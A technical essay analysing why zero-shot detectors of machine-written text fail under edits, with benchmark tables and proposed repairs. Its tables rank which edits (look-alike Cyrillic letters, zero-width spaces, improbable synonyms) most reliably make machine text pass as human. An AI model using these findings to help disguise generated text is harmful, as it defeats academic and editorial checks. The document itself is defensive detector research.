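When $G$ is 1, the two groups have the same average, and when it is 2, their averages have swapped. Constant noise divides the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it does not affect $G$. After 18 typing errors, $G$ is 4.6 for rank, 3.1 for average probability, 2.8 for log-rank, and between 2.0 and 2.1 for all three versions of DetectGPT.

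Log-rank ended at an AUROC of 0.02, while DetectGPT ended at 0.15 with ten copies and 0.31 with one. If DetectGPT had lost as large a share of its gap as log-rank did, it would have ended at 0.05 with ten copies and 0.20 with one. Noise therefore explains more than half of the difference from log-rank with one copy, but only a small part with ten.

DetectGPT keeps a modest advantage over log-rank. If every typing error did equal damage, log-rank's gap would close after about six errors and DetectGPT's after eight or nine, so DetectGPT would withstand about a third more. In the worked example, it withstood 2.7 times as many as the log-likelihood score. The gaps probably close sooner in practice, since Wang and colleagues saw DetectGPT fall below chance within the range of two to six errors. The first few errors may do more damage than later ones, and edits also change the spread, which the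 formula holds constant.

Rank fails first, then log-rank and average probability, then DetectGPT, which matches the derivation. Normalising makes no difference to $G$ here, which also fits, because dividing by the copies' spread brings the score closer to zero sooner but can't change the edit at which the difference itself reaches zero.

### DetectRL and its opposite result

In DetectRL, DetectGPT does much worse than log-likelihood and log-rank both before and after editing, though rank does even worse after editing. The table gives the AUROC before editing and after two kinds of edit to the machine texts. The second column repeats the edit at which the 120-token example predicted failure, and the last column gives $G$ for character-level edits, then word-level edits.

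| Score | Predicted failure | Unedited | Character edits | Word edits | Share of gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1st | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.3 / 2.8 |
| LRR | 2nd | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.4 / 0.9 |
| Log-likelihood | 3rd | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.5 / 1.2 |
| Log-rank | 3rd | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.4 / 1.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 3rd | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.6 / 1.6 |
| Binoculars | 3rd | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
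| NPR | 4th | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 2.8 / 3.5 |
| DetectGPT | 4th or 7th | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.16 | no gap to lose |
| Entropy (low = machine) | 8th | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 2.2 / 1.5 |

DetectGPT's AUROC was only 0.53 before editing, which explains much of its result afterward. It could barely separate the two groups, so any edit that lowered the machine texts' scores put them below the human texts. The edits moved DetectGPT's scores by about 1.0 times their spread, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 for the log-likelihood score. This smaller shift would be expected if most of an edit's effect cancels, although noise would also make the shift look smaller.

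The substitute scoring model is one likely reason DetectGPT started so low, since DetectGPT was also close to chance when Wang and colleagues scored GPT-4's text with GPT-2 Small. But NPR used the same scoring model and the same kind of copies, and it started at 0.78, so any explanation must also account for why NPR did better.

The quality of the refills may explain the difference between DetectGPT and NPR. Wu and colleagues made the copies with T5-small, and weaker refill models lowered DetectGPT's accuracy in Su and colleagues' tests. Suppose the refills are poor enough to damage human and machine texts equally. DetectGPT subtracts the copies' score from the original's, so the difference is the same for both groups and can't separate them. NPR divides the copies' log-rank by the original's, which is lower for machine text, so the same damage still produces a higher ratio for machine text.

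If a machine text has a total log-rank of 96, a human text has 144, and the refills add 30 to each, their ratios are 1.31 and 1.21, so NPR still separates them. Suppose five edits to the machine text each add 10 to the original's total and 8.5 to the average total of its copies. The original's total would rise to 146, about the same as the human text's, so plain log-rank would be close to guessing. The extra log-rank in the copies would shrink from 30 to 22.5, and the machine text's NPR would fall to 1.15, well below the human text's 1.21.

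This accounts for all four results: DetectGPT near chance and NPR reasonably accurate before editing, DetectGPT far below chance afterwards, and NPR below plain log-rank. It remains a conjecture, because nobody has rerun DetectRL with better refills. A rerun would take little compute and would settle whether the two studies conflict. Until then, Wang and colleagues' results are the better guide to DetectGPT's performance under good conditions, and DetectRL's are the better guide to its performance with a substitute scoring model and a small refill model.

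### Checking the predicted order

The derivation's predictions for the simple scores are fairly accurate in DetectRL too. Rank loses far more of its gap than log-rank or log-likelihood, and those two stay close together. LRR holds up at least as well as log-likelihood under the word edits, as predicted. It also loses no more than log-likelihood under the misspellings, contrary to the prediction that it would fail first there.

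Fast-DetectGPT behaved as expected in one respect, since misspellings, which split into several tokens, hurt it less than replacement words did. Its AUROC was 0.62 under the misspellings and fell to 0.32 under the word replacements.

Binoculars withstands edits better than the derivation predicts. It should fail at about the same edit as the log-likelihood score, but it lost only about 0.6 of its gap when log-likelihood lost more than all of its own. Cui and colleagues' measurements on texts from the RAID benchmark are consistent with this. If human texts average about 1, look-alike letters throughout the documents closed roughly two thirds of Binoculars' gap. That was still enough to move the mean score past the detector's threshold, while invisible spaces did not move it that far. The worked example probably assumed too small a starting gap for Binoculars, or too small a rise in the expected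 surprise after an edit.

The entropy result needs more care because the published numbers look like robustness. Wu and colleagues report that AUROC rose from 0.26 before editing to between 0.63 and 0.77 after, and they describe low entropy as the sign of a machine. Under that rule, the edits would have had to lower the entropy of the machine texts, but unexpected words normally raise entropy by making a model less certain. The numbers make sense if the calculation treated high entropy as the sign, as Bao and colleagues did when they got a similarly low AUROC of 0.27 on ChatGPT's text.

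The table above therefore reverses the published values. With the direction that works on unedited text, entropy starts at 0.74 and falls to between 0.23 and 0.37. It lost more of its gap than log-likelihood did, even though it ranked among the most robust scores in the example. Edits have no direct effect on entropy, but its gap is small, and a misspelling that splits into several tokens adds new high-entropy positions, which the example left out.

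### Why human texts need editing too

A test that edits only the machine texts can hide a detector's flaws. Wang and colleagues also tested another kind of detector, SimpleAI's classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers, and its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.98 after 18 typing errors. Misspelling a text can't make it more machine-written, so the classifier was probably treating misspellings, or something that comes with them, as a sign of machine writing. It might then falsely flag people who spell badly, and a test with clean human texts wouldn't reveal this.

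DetectRL includes the opposite experiment, in which only the human texts are edited. The log-likelihood detector's result rose from 0.89 to 0.995, and the rank detector's from 0.84 to 0.996. DetectGPT, which barely separated the unedited groups, reached 0.88. Wu and colleagues suggest that human texts inherently contain more adversarial features, which the edits emphasise. A simpler explanation is that the edits add improbable words, which shift these scores towards "human" whoever wrote the text.

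Neither experiment had typing errors in both the human and the machine texts, but the bell-curve calculation gives an estimate of their combined effect on the log-likelihood score. Editing the machine texts lowered $\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$ by 1.61, and editing the human texts raised it by 1.36, so editing both would lower it from 1.24 to about 0.99.

| | Human texts unedited | Human texts edited |
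|---|---|---|
| **Machine texts unedited** | 0.89 | 0.995 |
| **Machine texts edited** | 0.36 | about 0.84 (estimate) |

With errors in both groups, the score should rank texts almost as well as before, but a threshold set on clean texts would no longer work. Suppose the detector's builder sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of clean human texts. Under the same assumptions, the detector would catch about 54% of clean machine texts but under 2% of the edited ones, because the errors lower the scores of both groups. It would also wrongly flag hardly any human texts with typing errors. AUROC doesn't measure this failure because it depends only on how the texts rank against each other.

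A complete test therefore measures all four combinations in the table and reports error rates at a threshold fixed in advance. *Relational Over-Regularization* (Park and Kim, 2026) follows part of this design. It alters the human texts as well as the machine texts to find out whether a change in performance reflects the detector's robustness or a shift in its decision boundary. It also reports wrongly flagged human texts and missed machine texts separately. The alterations are paraphrases, back-translations and other rewrites, so the results don't show how token-probability scores respond to a few changed words.

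### Low false positive rates

Even on unedited text, a detector with an AUROC above 0.5 can catch fewer machine texts than random flagging would. When Wang and colleagues scored GPT-4's texts with GPT-2 Small, random flagging at a 5% false positive rate would have caught 5% of the machine texts. At that rate, log-rank, with an AUROC of 0.66, also caught 5%. Average probability (AUROC 0.62) caught 2.2% and DetectGPT with ten copies (AUROC 0.56) caught 2.0%, because the texts they scored as most machine-like were disproportionately human.

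In DetectRL, Binoculars also performs worse at a fixed threshold than its AUROC might suggest. Its AUROC on texts with word-level edits was a respectable 0.73, but at the threshold that Wu and colleagues chose to balance the two kinds of error, it caught 57% of the edited machine texts with a precision of 83%. The test set had equal numbers of human and machine texts, so it also flagged about 12% of the human ones. Few institutions could accept that rate. Radvand and colleagues cite a case in which a New York court annulled a finding of academic misconduct involving a 100% score from Turnitin's detector, because the university had neither considered contrary evidence nor given the student a meaningful hearing.

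If edits make machine texts score as more human than human texts, choosing a new threshold on edited texts doesn't fix the detector. LRR's F1 score on DetectRL's edited texts was 31% with a threshold fitted to unedited texts and 29% with one fitted to edited texts. (F1 combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct.) Training on similarly edited texts did help RoBERTa, a classifier that can learn new features as well as a new threshold. Its F1 on edited texts was 64% after training on unedited texts and 99% after training on edited ones.

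Measuring a low false positive rate takes many human texts. With 500, as in Wang and colleagues' test set, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate depends on the 25 texts with the most machine-like scores, and the true rate could easily be from 3% to 7%. A threshold set for 1% would depend on only five texts. If a detector flags none of $n$ human texts, statisticians usually take $3/n$ as the upper limit on its true false positive rate at 95% confidence. A claimed rate of 0.01% would therefore need about 30,000 human texts with no false flags to support it. If the detector's users will submit texts with typing errors or texts by non-native writers, the false positive rate needs to be measured separately for each of those groups.

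### Newer generators and other languages

*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests that covers languages besides English. It has 3.46 million texts in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Its generators are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, which are newer than DetectRL's but still date from 2025 or earlier. The local edits insert, replace or delete characters, or add invisible ones.

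Each result is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising human texts and one for recognising machine texts. On a balanced test set, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts and catches no machine texts gets an F1 of 66% for the human class and 0% for the machine class, an average of 33.1%. A score near 33% at a 1% false positive rate therefore means the detector caught almost no machine texts.

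| Score | Unedited, best threshold | Edited, best threshold | Unedited, 1% false positives | Edited, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 66.9% | 26.8% | 38.1% | 33.1% |
| Log-rank | 67.2% | 28.1% | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2% | 30.9% | 42.4% | 33.3% |
| Binoculars | 75.9% | 45.6% | 59.8% | 36.2% |

Judging from the averages, at a 1% false positive rate the log-likelihood score caught about 5% of the unedited machine texts and almost none of the edited ones, while Binoculars caught about 30% and 3%. These rates are approximate because an average over languages and edits doesn't convert exactly into a single rate. Some other entries, including 18% for LRR on unedited text, are lower than any detector with a 1% false positive rate could score. Either some thresholds didn't keep the false positive rate at 1% on the test texts or something went wrong in the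 calculation.

The "best" thresholds come from the training texts. With them, log-likelihood scores 26.8% on edited text, below the 33.3% for calling every text human. A score that low implies that the detector was still flagging many human texts, about a quarter of them if it caught no machine texts. Someone relying on it would have wrongly accused human writers without reliably catching machine text.

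Binoculars again does best of the four, but its clear lead in AUROC nearly disappears at a strict threshold. The trained classifiers do far better, with multilingual versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa scoring 96% and 98% on the edited texts at a 1% false positive rate.

The language of the text affected scores less than the kind of alteration did. Wu and colleagues averaged scores over four detectors and eight ways of altering or rewriting the text, and found a range from 41% in Russian to 47% in Chinese. Averages for the different alterations ranged from 39% to 58%. Thresholds, however, don't carry over well between languages. When the detectors were applied to Arabic, Russian or Chinese after being set up on other languages, the statistical methods' scores fell by about 17%. A builder who sets a threshold on English texts would need to reset it using human writing in whichever of those languages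 the detector will be used for.

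## Whether locality or improbability does the damage

Rewriting a whole text changes far more words than a few typing errors do, yet it often harms a token-probability detector less. One possible reason is locality, because damage concentrated in a few places may affect a score more than damage spread over the text. The other is improbability, because language models assign low probability to typing errors and clumsy synonyms but fairly high probability to the words a paraphrasing model writes. Most published tests changed both factors at once, but together their results favour improbability.

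### Wang and colleagues' comparison

Wang and colleagues edited the machine texts from their stress test at several widths, from single words to whole texts. The narrowest edits replaced single words with synonyms, either from the WordNet dictionary or from the language model LLaMA, using the surrounding sentence as context. T5 refilled short masked spans. Pegasus, a paraphrasing model, rewrote sentences one at a time. DIPPER, another paraphraser, rewrote whole texts and could reorder, split and merge sentences. The edit budget was measured with BERTScore, which scores how similar two texts are in meaning.

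At the same BERTScore, word substitution hurt detection more than sentence or paragraph paraphrasing did, and it reduced the zero-shot detectors' AUROC to close to 0. DetectGPT was slightly more robust than the simple scores to word substitution, but it had no such advantage against wider rewriting.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to locality. They say local changes lower next-token probabilities more, while a wider rewrite spreads the decrease over longer spans and so has less effect overall.

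### Spreading a loss does not reduce it

The log-likelihood score is an average, so it depends on the total log probability lost, not on where in the text the loss falls. Two words that lose 13 each and 26 words that lose 1 each both take 26 off the total, which lowers the score of a 120-token text by 0.217.

Spreading the same loss over more tokens does more damage to some other scores, such as average probability. If one token with a probability of 0.3 loses 13 in log probability, its probability falls to almost zero, which lowers the sum of probabilities by 0.3. If 13 such tokens lose 1 each, their probabilities fall to 0.11, which lowers the sum by 2.5.

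Normalised DetectGPT is an exception, because it divides by the spread of its copies' scores, and one very improbable word widens that spread more than many mildly improbable ones. In the earlier example, a loss of 26 lowers the normalised score from 3.00 to 1.94 if two words cause it, but only to 2.45 if 26 words share it. However, Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in scores without this divisor.

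Locality can also matter through follow-on effects. Scattering twelve replaced words through a text leaves twelve places where the generator chose the neighbouring words to suit the old ones, while replacing twelve words in a row leaves only one. In the running example, each edit does damage of 13, of which 3 comes from follow-on effects, so removing nearly all of these effects would reduce the damage by less than a quarter.

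If wider rewriting lowers the average log probability much less than a few local edits do, it must also lower the total by less. Wang and colleagues' explanation does not give a reason why it would.

### Why a paraphrase can lose less

The samples that Wang and colleagues print suggest that detectors are misled by the improbability of the new words rather than the locality of the edits. The dictionary method turned a "poll" into a "crown", "time" into "clock" and a "question" into an "interrogative sentence". Letting LLaMA choose the synonyms didn't make them fluent, since one sample contains "That's survey from 33 percent". Pegasus's version of the same sentence, "It was up from 33 percent in 2008", contains nothing to which a language model would assign a low probability.

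In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three commercial models rewrote personal narratives by people, and GPT-2, which had no part in the rewriting, scored both versions. Perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which correspond to log-likelihood gains of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04. The result shows that replacing words throughout a text need not make it less probable, although a rewrite could still lower the log-likelihood of machine text, which starts out more predictable than these narratives.

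A detector can perform almost as well after a fluent rewrite. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), a T5 paraphraser lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by 1.5 to 2.7 points, from starting values of 92 to 97, on three combinations of dataset and generator.

Improbability may also explain why DetectGPT leads only on word-level edits. Most of the altered copies it compares with the text keep a substituted word, so that word's low probability mostly cancels out of the comparison. A full paraphrase replaces the generator's wording, which removes the local peak in probability that DetectGPT measures. Suppose a paraphraser rewrites the whole 120-token text, lowering its average log-probability per token from −2.0 to −2.2. If human text averages −2.5, the log-likelihood score keeps 60% of its gap to human text. But if T5's refills are about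 as probable as the paraphraser's words, DetectGPT's difference falls from 24 to roughly 0, the human level.

### Local but fluent edits

An experiment in the original DetectGPT paper best separates the two explanations. To imitate human revision, Mitchell and colleagues replaced a chosen share of each machine-written news text by masking random five-word spans and having T5-3B refill them. These edits are local, and T5 writes them to fit the surrounding text.

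DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced, but in Wang and colleagues' editing tests, typing errors in about 2% to 5% of the tokens made most detectors perform worse than chance. If the locality of the edits caused the damage, six rewritten spans in a 120-word text should have been at least as harmful as six misspellings.

In the running example, each word refilled by T5 lowers the total log probability by about 1.33, while a misplaced word lowers it by 13. Refilling 30 of 120 words therefore lowers it by about 40, as much as three misplaced words. DetectGPT's difference should fall by only about a quarter, from 24 to 18, because replacing one T5 word with another changes the log probability little on average. It would still be well above the threshold of 12.

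The setup favours DetectGPT in one respect. T5-3B probably made both the revisions and the detector's copies, since Mitchell and colleagues used it for almost all their experiments. A person revising a text would choose less predictable words than T5 does, so the result is better evidence about fluent edits than about human ones.

Entropy became slightly better at detecting machine-generated text as more of the text was replaced, up to 24%, though it remained the least accurate score on average. The improvement probably doesn't show that entropy is robust to editing, because Mitchell and colleagues treated high entropy as a sign of machine-generated text, and edits tend to raise entropy.

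They also tested the contrast in DetectGPT by filling the masks in its copies with random words from T5's vocabulary. Detection was poor, as the curvature argument predicts for copies that aren't fluent.

### Twelve kinds of edit compared

Zhou, He and Sun (2024), in *Navigating the Shadows*, applied twelve kinds of edit to news, essays and research writing by ChatGPT, ranging from changing a few characters to rewriting the whole text. They tested each edit against two detectors based on text statistics, DetectGPT and the commercial GPTZero, which caught 71% and 87% of the unedited machine texts. They also measured each edited text's perplexity under LLaMA-2, its similarity in meaning to the original, and its quality, which GPT-3.5 rated from 0 to 10. The table orders the edits by perplexity, and its last two columns give the drop, in percentage points, in the share of machine texts each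 detector caught.

| Edit | Perplexity | Similarity | Quality | DetectGPT | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 100 | 8.9 | | |
| Punctuation removed | 7.5 | 99 | 8.2 | 23 | 25 |
| Words run together | 8.0 | 99 | 8.8 | 18 | 24 |
| Sentences replaced by a language model | 8.7 | 82 | 4.7 | 15 | 39 |
| Spaces inserted | 9.0 | 97 | 8.2 | 35 | 12 |
| DIPPER paraphrase | 9.8 | 81 | 7.4 | 29 | 42 |
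| Some sentences translated to French and back | 10.0 | 92 | 7.9 | 30 | 14 |
| Capitalisation of first letters changed | 10.1 | 100 | 7.1 | 44 | 80 |
| Adverbs inserted | 12.7 | 98 | 4.3 | 64 | 71 |
| Whole text translated to French and back | 20.2 | 86 | 6.9 | 38 | 19 |
| Keyboard typos | 23.1 | 80 | 4.0 | 71 | 37 |
| Spelling errors | 24.6 | 87 | 3.5 | 70 | 63 |
| Words replaced by BERT | 29.8 | 67 | 3.0 | 69 | 84 |

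For DetectGPT, the damage follows perplexity closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the twelve edits, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The four edits that rewrite whole sentences or more rank the same by damage as by perplexity. Local edits of similar width can also do very different amounts of harm. DetectGPT lost 18 points to run-together words and 71 to keyboard typos, which left it catching fewer than 1% of machine texts.

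One result gives locality some support. Translating the whole text to French and back raised perplexity to 20.2, close to the 23.1 for typos, but reduced DetectGPT's performance only about half as much as typos did. If Zhou and colleagues used the normalised version of DetectGPT, its sensitivity to concentrated losses could explain part of the difference. A few badly garbled translations could also have raised the average perplexity without affecting most texts.

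GPTZero fits the pattern less well, with a rank correlation of 0.49. It lost 80 points to changed capitals but 37 to typos. Its makers don't publish exactly how it works, and it may clean up some errors or use evidence other than token probabilities.

The word edits that harmed DetectGPT most also harmed the writing most. Misspellings, typos and BERT's word replacements lowered the rated quality from 8.9 to between 3 and 4, while DIPPER's paraphrases lowered it only to 7.4. BERT replaced up to a fifth of the words, and the resulting texts had the highest perplexity of all, so a word isn't necessarily probable just because a model chose it.

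### Does a similarity budget compare edits fairly?

BERTScore represents each token by a vector that depends on its context, matches it with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. It does not directly penalize improbable wording. Suppose 12 of 120 words are replaced with bad synonyms that match the originals at only 0.4, while the other words match perfectly. The average is 0.94. A paraphrase in which every token matches at 0.94 gets the same score. At a drop of 13 in log-probability per edit, the twelve synonyms lower the average log-likelihood by 1.3, more than twice the gap between machine and human text. The paraphrase may contain no very improbable words.

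Zhou and colleagues' results include a real case of this, with a different similarity measure. Keyboard typos, DIPPER's paraphrases and replaced sentences left the text about equally similar to the original, with scores of 80.4, 80.5 and 81.9. DetectGPT lost 71 points on the typos, 29 on the paraphrases and 15 on the replaced sentences, so the edits with higher perplexity did more damage. Over all twelve edits, damage to DetectGPT has a rank correlation of 0.90 with perplexity but only 0.30 with lost similarity.

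Wang and colleagues' ordering is probably real, but a similarity budget can't explain it, because the detector doesn't measure similarity. Such a budget is reasonable for testing edits that preserve meaning, but a test of text that a teacher or editor would accept should limit the loss of quality instead. That limit would allow far fewer typos and bad synonyms than paraphrases, and might reverse the ordering.

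### When rewriting makes text look more like a machine's

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compares synonym edits with DIPPER paraphrases of the same RAID benchmark texts. The synonym edits replaced about a fifth of the words with close candidates from BERT. They stayed closer to the original meaning than the paraphrases did (sentence similarity of 0.92 against 0.87), but lowered every zero-shot detector's AUROC more. The last three columns show the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

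| Score | AUROC, unedited | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Caught, unedited | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 23% | 9% | 7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 69% | 22% | 59% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 74% | 30% | 68% |

Paraphrasing with DIPPER raised AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Both detectors measure token probability relative to the scoring model's expected value at each position. DIPPER's wording may be less probable than the original in absolute terms and still exceed that expected value.

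The gain in AUROC overstates how well the detectors handle paraphrased text. At the strict threshold, every detector caught fewer paraphrased texts than unedited ones, and log-likelihood and log-rank caught slightly fewer paraphrases than synonym-edited texts. Paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more alike, so fewer reached the extreme values that a 1% false positive rate requires. The gain also disappeared when Shill and Nandi paraphrased the human texts too, with AUROC falling to 0.81 for Binoculars and 0.73 for Fast-DetectGPT. At their original thresholds, the two detectors flagged 14% and 20% of the paraphrased human texts. They were partly detecting DIPPER's writing, regardless of who wrote the original, so people who run their own work through a paraphrasing tool risk being wrongly flagged.

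*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) found that word edits did the most damage to simple scores. The simplest of its three word-level strategies reduced the benchmark's overall score by 97% for log-likelihood, 62% for Fast-DetectGPT and 41% for Binoculars. The two more elaborate strategies did about the same damage.

Creanga and Dinu report that rewriting can strengthen the machine signal. They had Mistral-7B rewrite machine texts three times to sound more human, and verb variety rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human average of 0.57. A trained RoBERTa classifier still detected 95% of the rewrites, but its mean score fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491, so the texts did not become easier for it to detect. The rise in verb variety may be partly due to length. Verb variety is the number of distinct verbs divided by the total number of verbs, which tends to be higher in shorter texts, and the rewrites averaged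 18 verbs, compared with 50 in the originals. The classifier also doesn't use token probabilities, so Shill and Nandi's results are the better evidence for zero-shot detectors.

Paraphrasing by a strong model can still substantially weaken detection. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5 and the small model Phi-2 paraphrase scientific text that GPT-5 had written, with GPT-J as the scoring model. The log-likelihood score's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.62 for GPT-5's paraphrases and 0.49 for Phi-2's. Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.82 to 0.64 for GPT-5's and 0.72 for Phi-2's. A paraphraser has to avoid the original wording, so even GPT-5 may use wording it would otherwise be less likely to produce when it paraphrases its own text.

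These results are compatible with improbability as the cause. A full rewrite should move a text's score towards that of the rewriter's own prose, which may be higher or lower than the original's. Improbable edits keep lowering the score as they accumulate. That would explain why word substitutions can take AUROC close to 0, while Phi-2's paraphrases left it near 0.5 for the log-likelihood score.

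### An experiment to separate the two

Improbability explains more of the evidence than locality does, though locality also contributes through follow-on effects and normalisation. But the published edits differ in too many ways at once to show how much each contributes. A direct test would make four versions of each machine-written text, replacing the same number of words each time, either scattered or in one block, with either fluent or improbable words. The replacements should come from a model that is neither the scoring model nor the one that makes DetectGPT's copies, and another model should check their fluency.

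In the running example, 12 of 120 words are replaced, and the gap between machine and human text is 0.5. The predicted changes in the log-likelihood score are as follows.

| | Scattered words | One block |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent replacements** | −0.13 | −0.13 or less of a fall |
| **Improbable replacements** | −1.30 | about −1.03 |

The results should differ mostly between rows if improbability is the main cause, and mostly between columns if locality is. Recording the log probability of every token would also show how much of each fall comes from the new words and how much from the words after them.

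For the log-likelihood score, this comparison measures how much total loss each kind of edit causes, because the total determines how much the score changes. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars need a second comparison, between scattered and concentrated edits that cause the same total loss. Any remaining difference in AUROC would be an effect of locality itself. The tester should also make the same edits to the human texts.

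## Repairing a detector and what each repair costs

Improbable words cause most of the errors on edited text, so the repair with the fewest drawbacks is to remove them before the scoring model processes the text. The other repairs change how the score is calculated, and most of them lose some accuracy on unedited text or need labelled examples.

### Cleaning look-alike and invisible characters

A look-alike letter is a different character with almost the same shape, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word. Replacing it with the Latin letter or deleting a zero-width space gives the scoring model the original tokens again. These are the only repairs that return the score to exactly what it was before the edit.

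Unicode's standard normalisation, NFKC, merges variants such as full-width letters with their ordinary forms, but it does not change Cyrillic letters or zero-width spaces. A builder also needs the Unicode Consortium's table of confusable characters and a list of invisible characters to delete. Accents need a separate rule, because Wang and colleagues' printed sample of look-alike edits includes accented letters, as in "Internêt".

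These rules can damage legitimate text. Cyrillic letters belong in Russian, accents carry meaning in French, and Persian and Hindi use invisible joining characters. It is safer to choose the rules by language and to replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. People also copy invisible characters from web pages without noticing, so finding some is weak evidence of deception.

La Cava and Tagarelli measured how often three detectors missed machine texts from RAID after eleven kinds of edit. The table shows results for some of these edits, and its last row gives the average over all eleven.

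| Edit | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Luminol-AIDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Look-alike letters | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.6% |
| Zero-width spaces | 40.8% | 96.6% | 0.2% |
| Synonyms | 70.3% | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| Paraphrase | 13.8% | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| Capitals swapped | 5.8% | 17.5% | 16.0% |
| Articles deleted | 1.1% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| Misspellings | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| *Average of eleven* | 22.0% | 32.7% | 9.4% |

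Cleaning the text can reverse two of the three most harmful edits, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. If it brought their miss rates back to the unedited level, Binoculars' average miss rate would fall from 22% to about 10%, and Fast-DetectGPT's from 33% to 16%. These averages are calculated and have not been tested, but cleaning takes so little effort that there is hardly a reason to leave it out.

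### Correcting the spelling

A spelling corrector has to guess which word the writer meant. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting grammatical errors before scoring, but they consider this more costly than their own fix and leave it to future work.

In the 120-token example, five misspellings lower the score of an average machine text from −2.00 to −2.54. If a corrector restores four of the words and turns the fifth into another wrong word, the score recovers to about −2.11, back above the halfway threshold of −2.25.

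Correcting misspellings also makes human texts look more like machine texts, because they too contain misspellings. Suppose human texts average one misspelling each, which lowers the total log probability by 13. Correcting it raises the human average from −2.50 to −2.39. If the builder keeps the threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate, the detector wrongly flags 11% of human texts. Raising the threshold to restore the 5% rate reduces the share of unedited machine texts caught from 64% to 47%.

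The loss may be smaller in practice. When Hans and colleagues corrected the grammar of essays by non-native speakers, Binoculars' scores hardly changed. But Binoculars may also gain little from correction, since it missed only 0.7% of the misspelled RAID texts. DetectRL's misspellings did more harm, so the benefit of correction depends on the kind of errors in the texts.

A language model asked to correct a text may replace unusual but correct words with more probable ones, which can make human writing look machine-generated. In Shill and Nandi's test, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged far more human texts after a paraphrasing model had rewritten them. A corrector that changes only non-words is safer, provided it leaves names and technical terms alone. However, it can't repair an odd synonym, because the word is spelled correctly.

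### Dropping the least probable tokens

Wang and colleagues tried a patch for DetectGPT that ignores extreme tokens. It finds a set percentage of each text's least probable tokens, stops T5 from replacing them and leaves their probabilities out of the score. They tested it on texts with typing errors and report these AUROCs:

| Version of DetectGPT | Unedited | Edited | Edited, with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
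| One copy | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Ten copies | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Ten copies, normalised | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The patch stops the scores from ranking the texts in reverse, but 0.60 is still close to random guessing. Under the bell-curve assumption, the normalised version regains only a quarter of its original gap between human and machine text.

In theory, the patch should do better. An edit harms DetectGPT mainly through the perturbed copies that lose the bad word, and with the patch every copy keeps it. Only the edit's follow-on effects on words that T5 replaces would remain. In the running example, these come to 0.15 × 3, or 0.45 per edit, so a machine text would cross the threshold at the 27th edit instead of the 7th.

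The shortfall may have two causes. A misspelling often splits into several tokens, so a fixed percentage may not cover them all. The patch also keeps T5 from replacing many of the unusual words in human text with likelier ones. Those replacements would raise the copies' log probability, which helps DetectGPT recognise human writing. Wang and colleagues report the patch's results only on edited text, so its effect on unedited text is unknown.

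Guo and colleagues' measurements on news text suggest how much evidence simpler scores would lose by ignoring the least probable tokens. Among the 15% least probable tokens, the average log-rank of human and machine text differed by 1.59, against 0.45 among the rest. Weighted by their numbers, the least probable tokens account for 0.24 of a total difference of 0.62, so dropping them would discard 38% of the evidence.

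We can use the same share to trim the 120-token example. The human and machine texts' total log probabilities differ by 60. If the 18 least probable tokens account for 38% of that difference, they contribute 23 and the other 102 tokens contribute 37. An edit lowers one token's log probability from −2 to −12 and those of later tokens by a total of 3.

Trimming removes the token at −12, but it then keeps another token that it would have removed without the edit. Suppose that token has a log probability of −4. Among the 102 remaining tokens, it replaces one at −2, which lowers their total by 2, and the follow-on effect lowers it by another 3. The total therefore falls by 5, compared with 13 without trimming.

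| Tokens in the average | Human–machine gap | Fall per edit | Edit that crosses the halfway threshold | Edit that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 3rd | 5th |
| All but the 18 least probable | 0.36 | 0.05 | 4th | 8th |
| Only the 18 least probable | 1.28 | 0.44 | 2nd | 3rd |

Trimming raises the number of edits needed to reach the halfway threshold by one and the number needed to close the gap by three. A milder version, which nobody seems to have tested, would count every log probability below −8 as −8. Each edit would then lower the total log probability by 9 instead of 13, and differences among moderately improbable words would remain.

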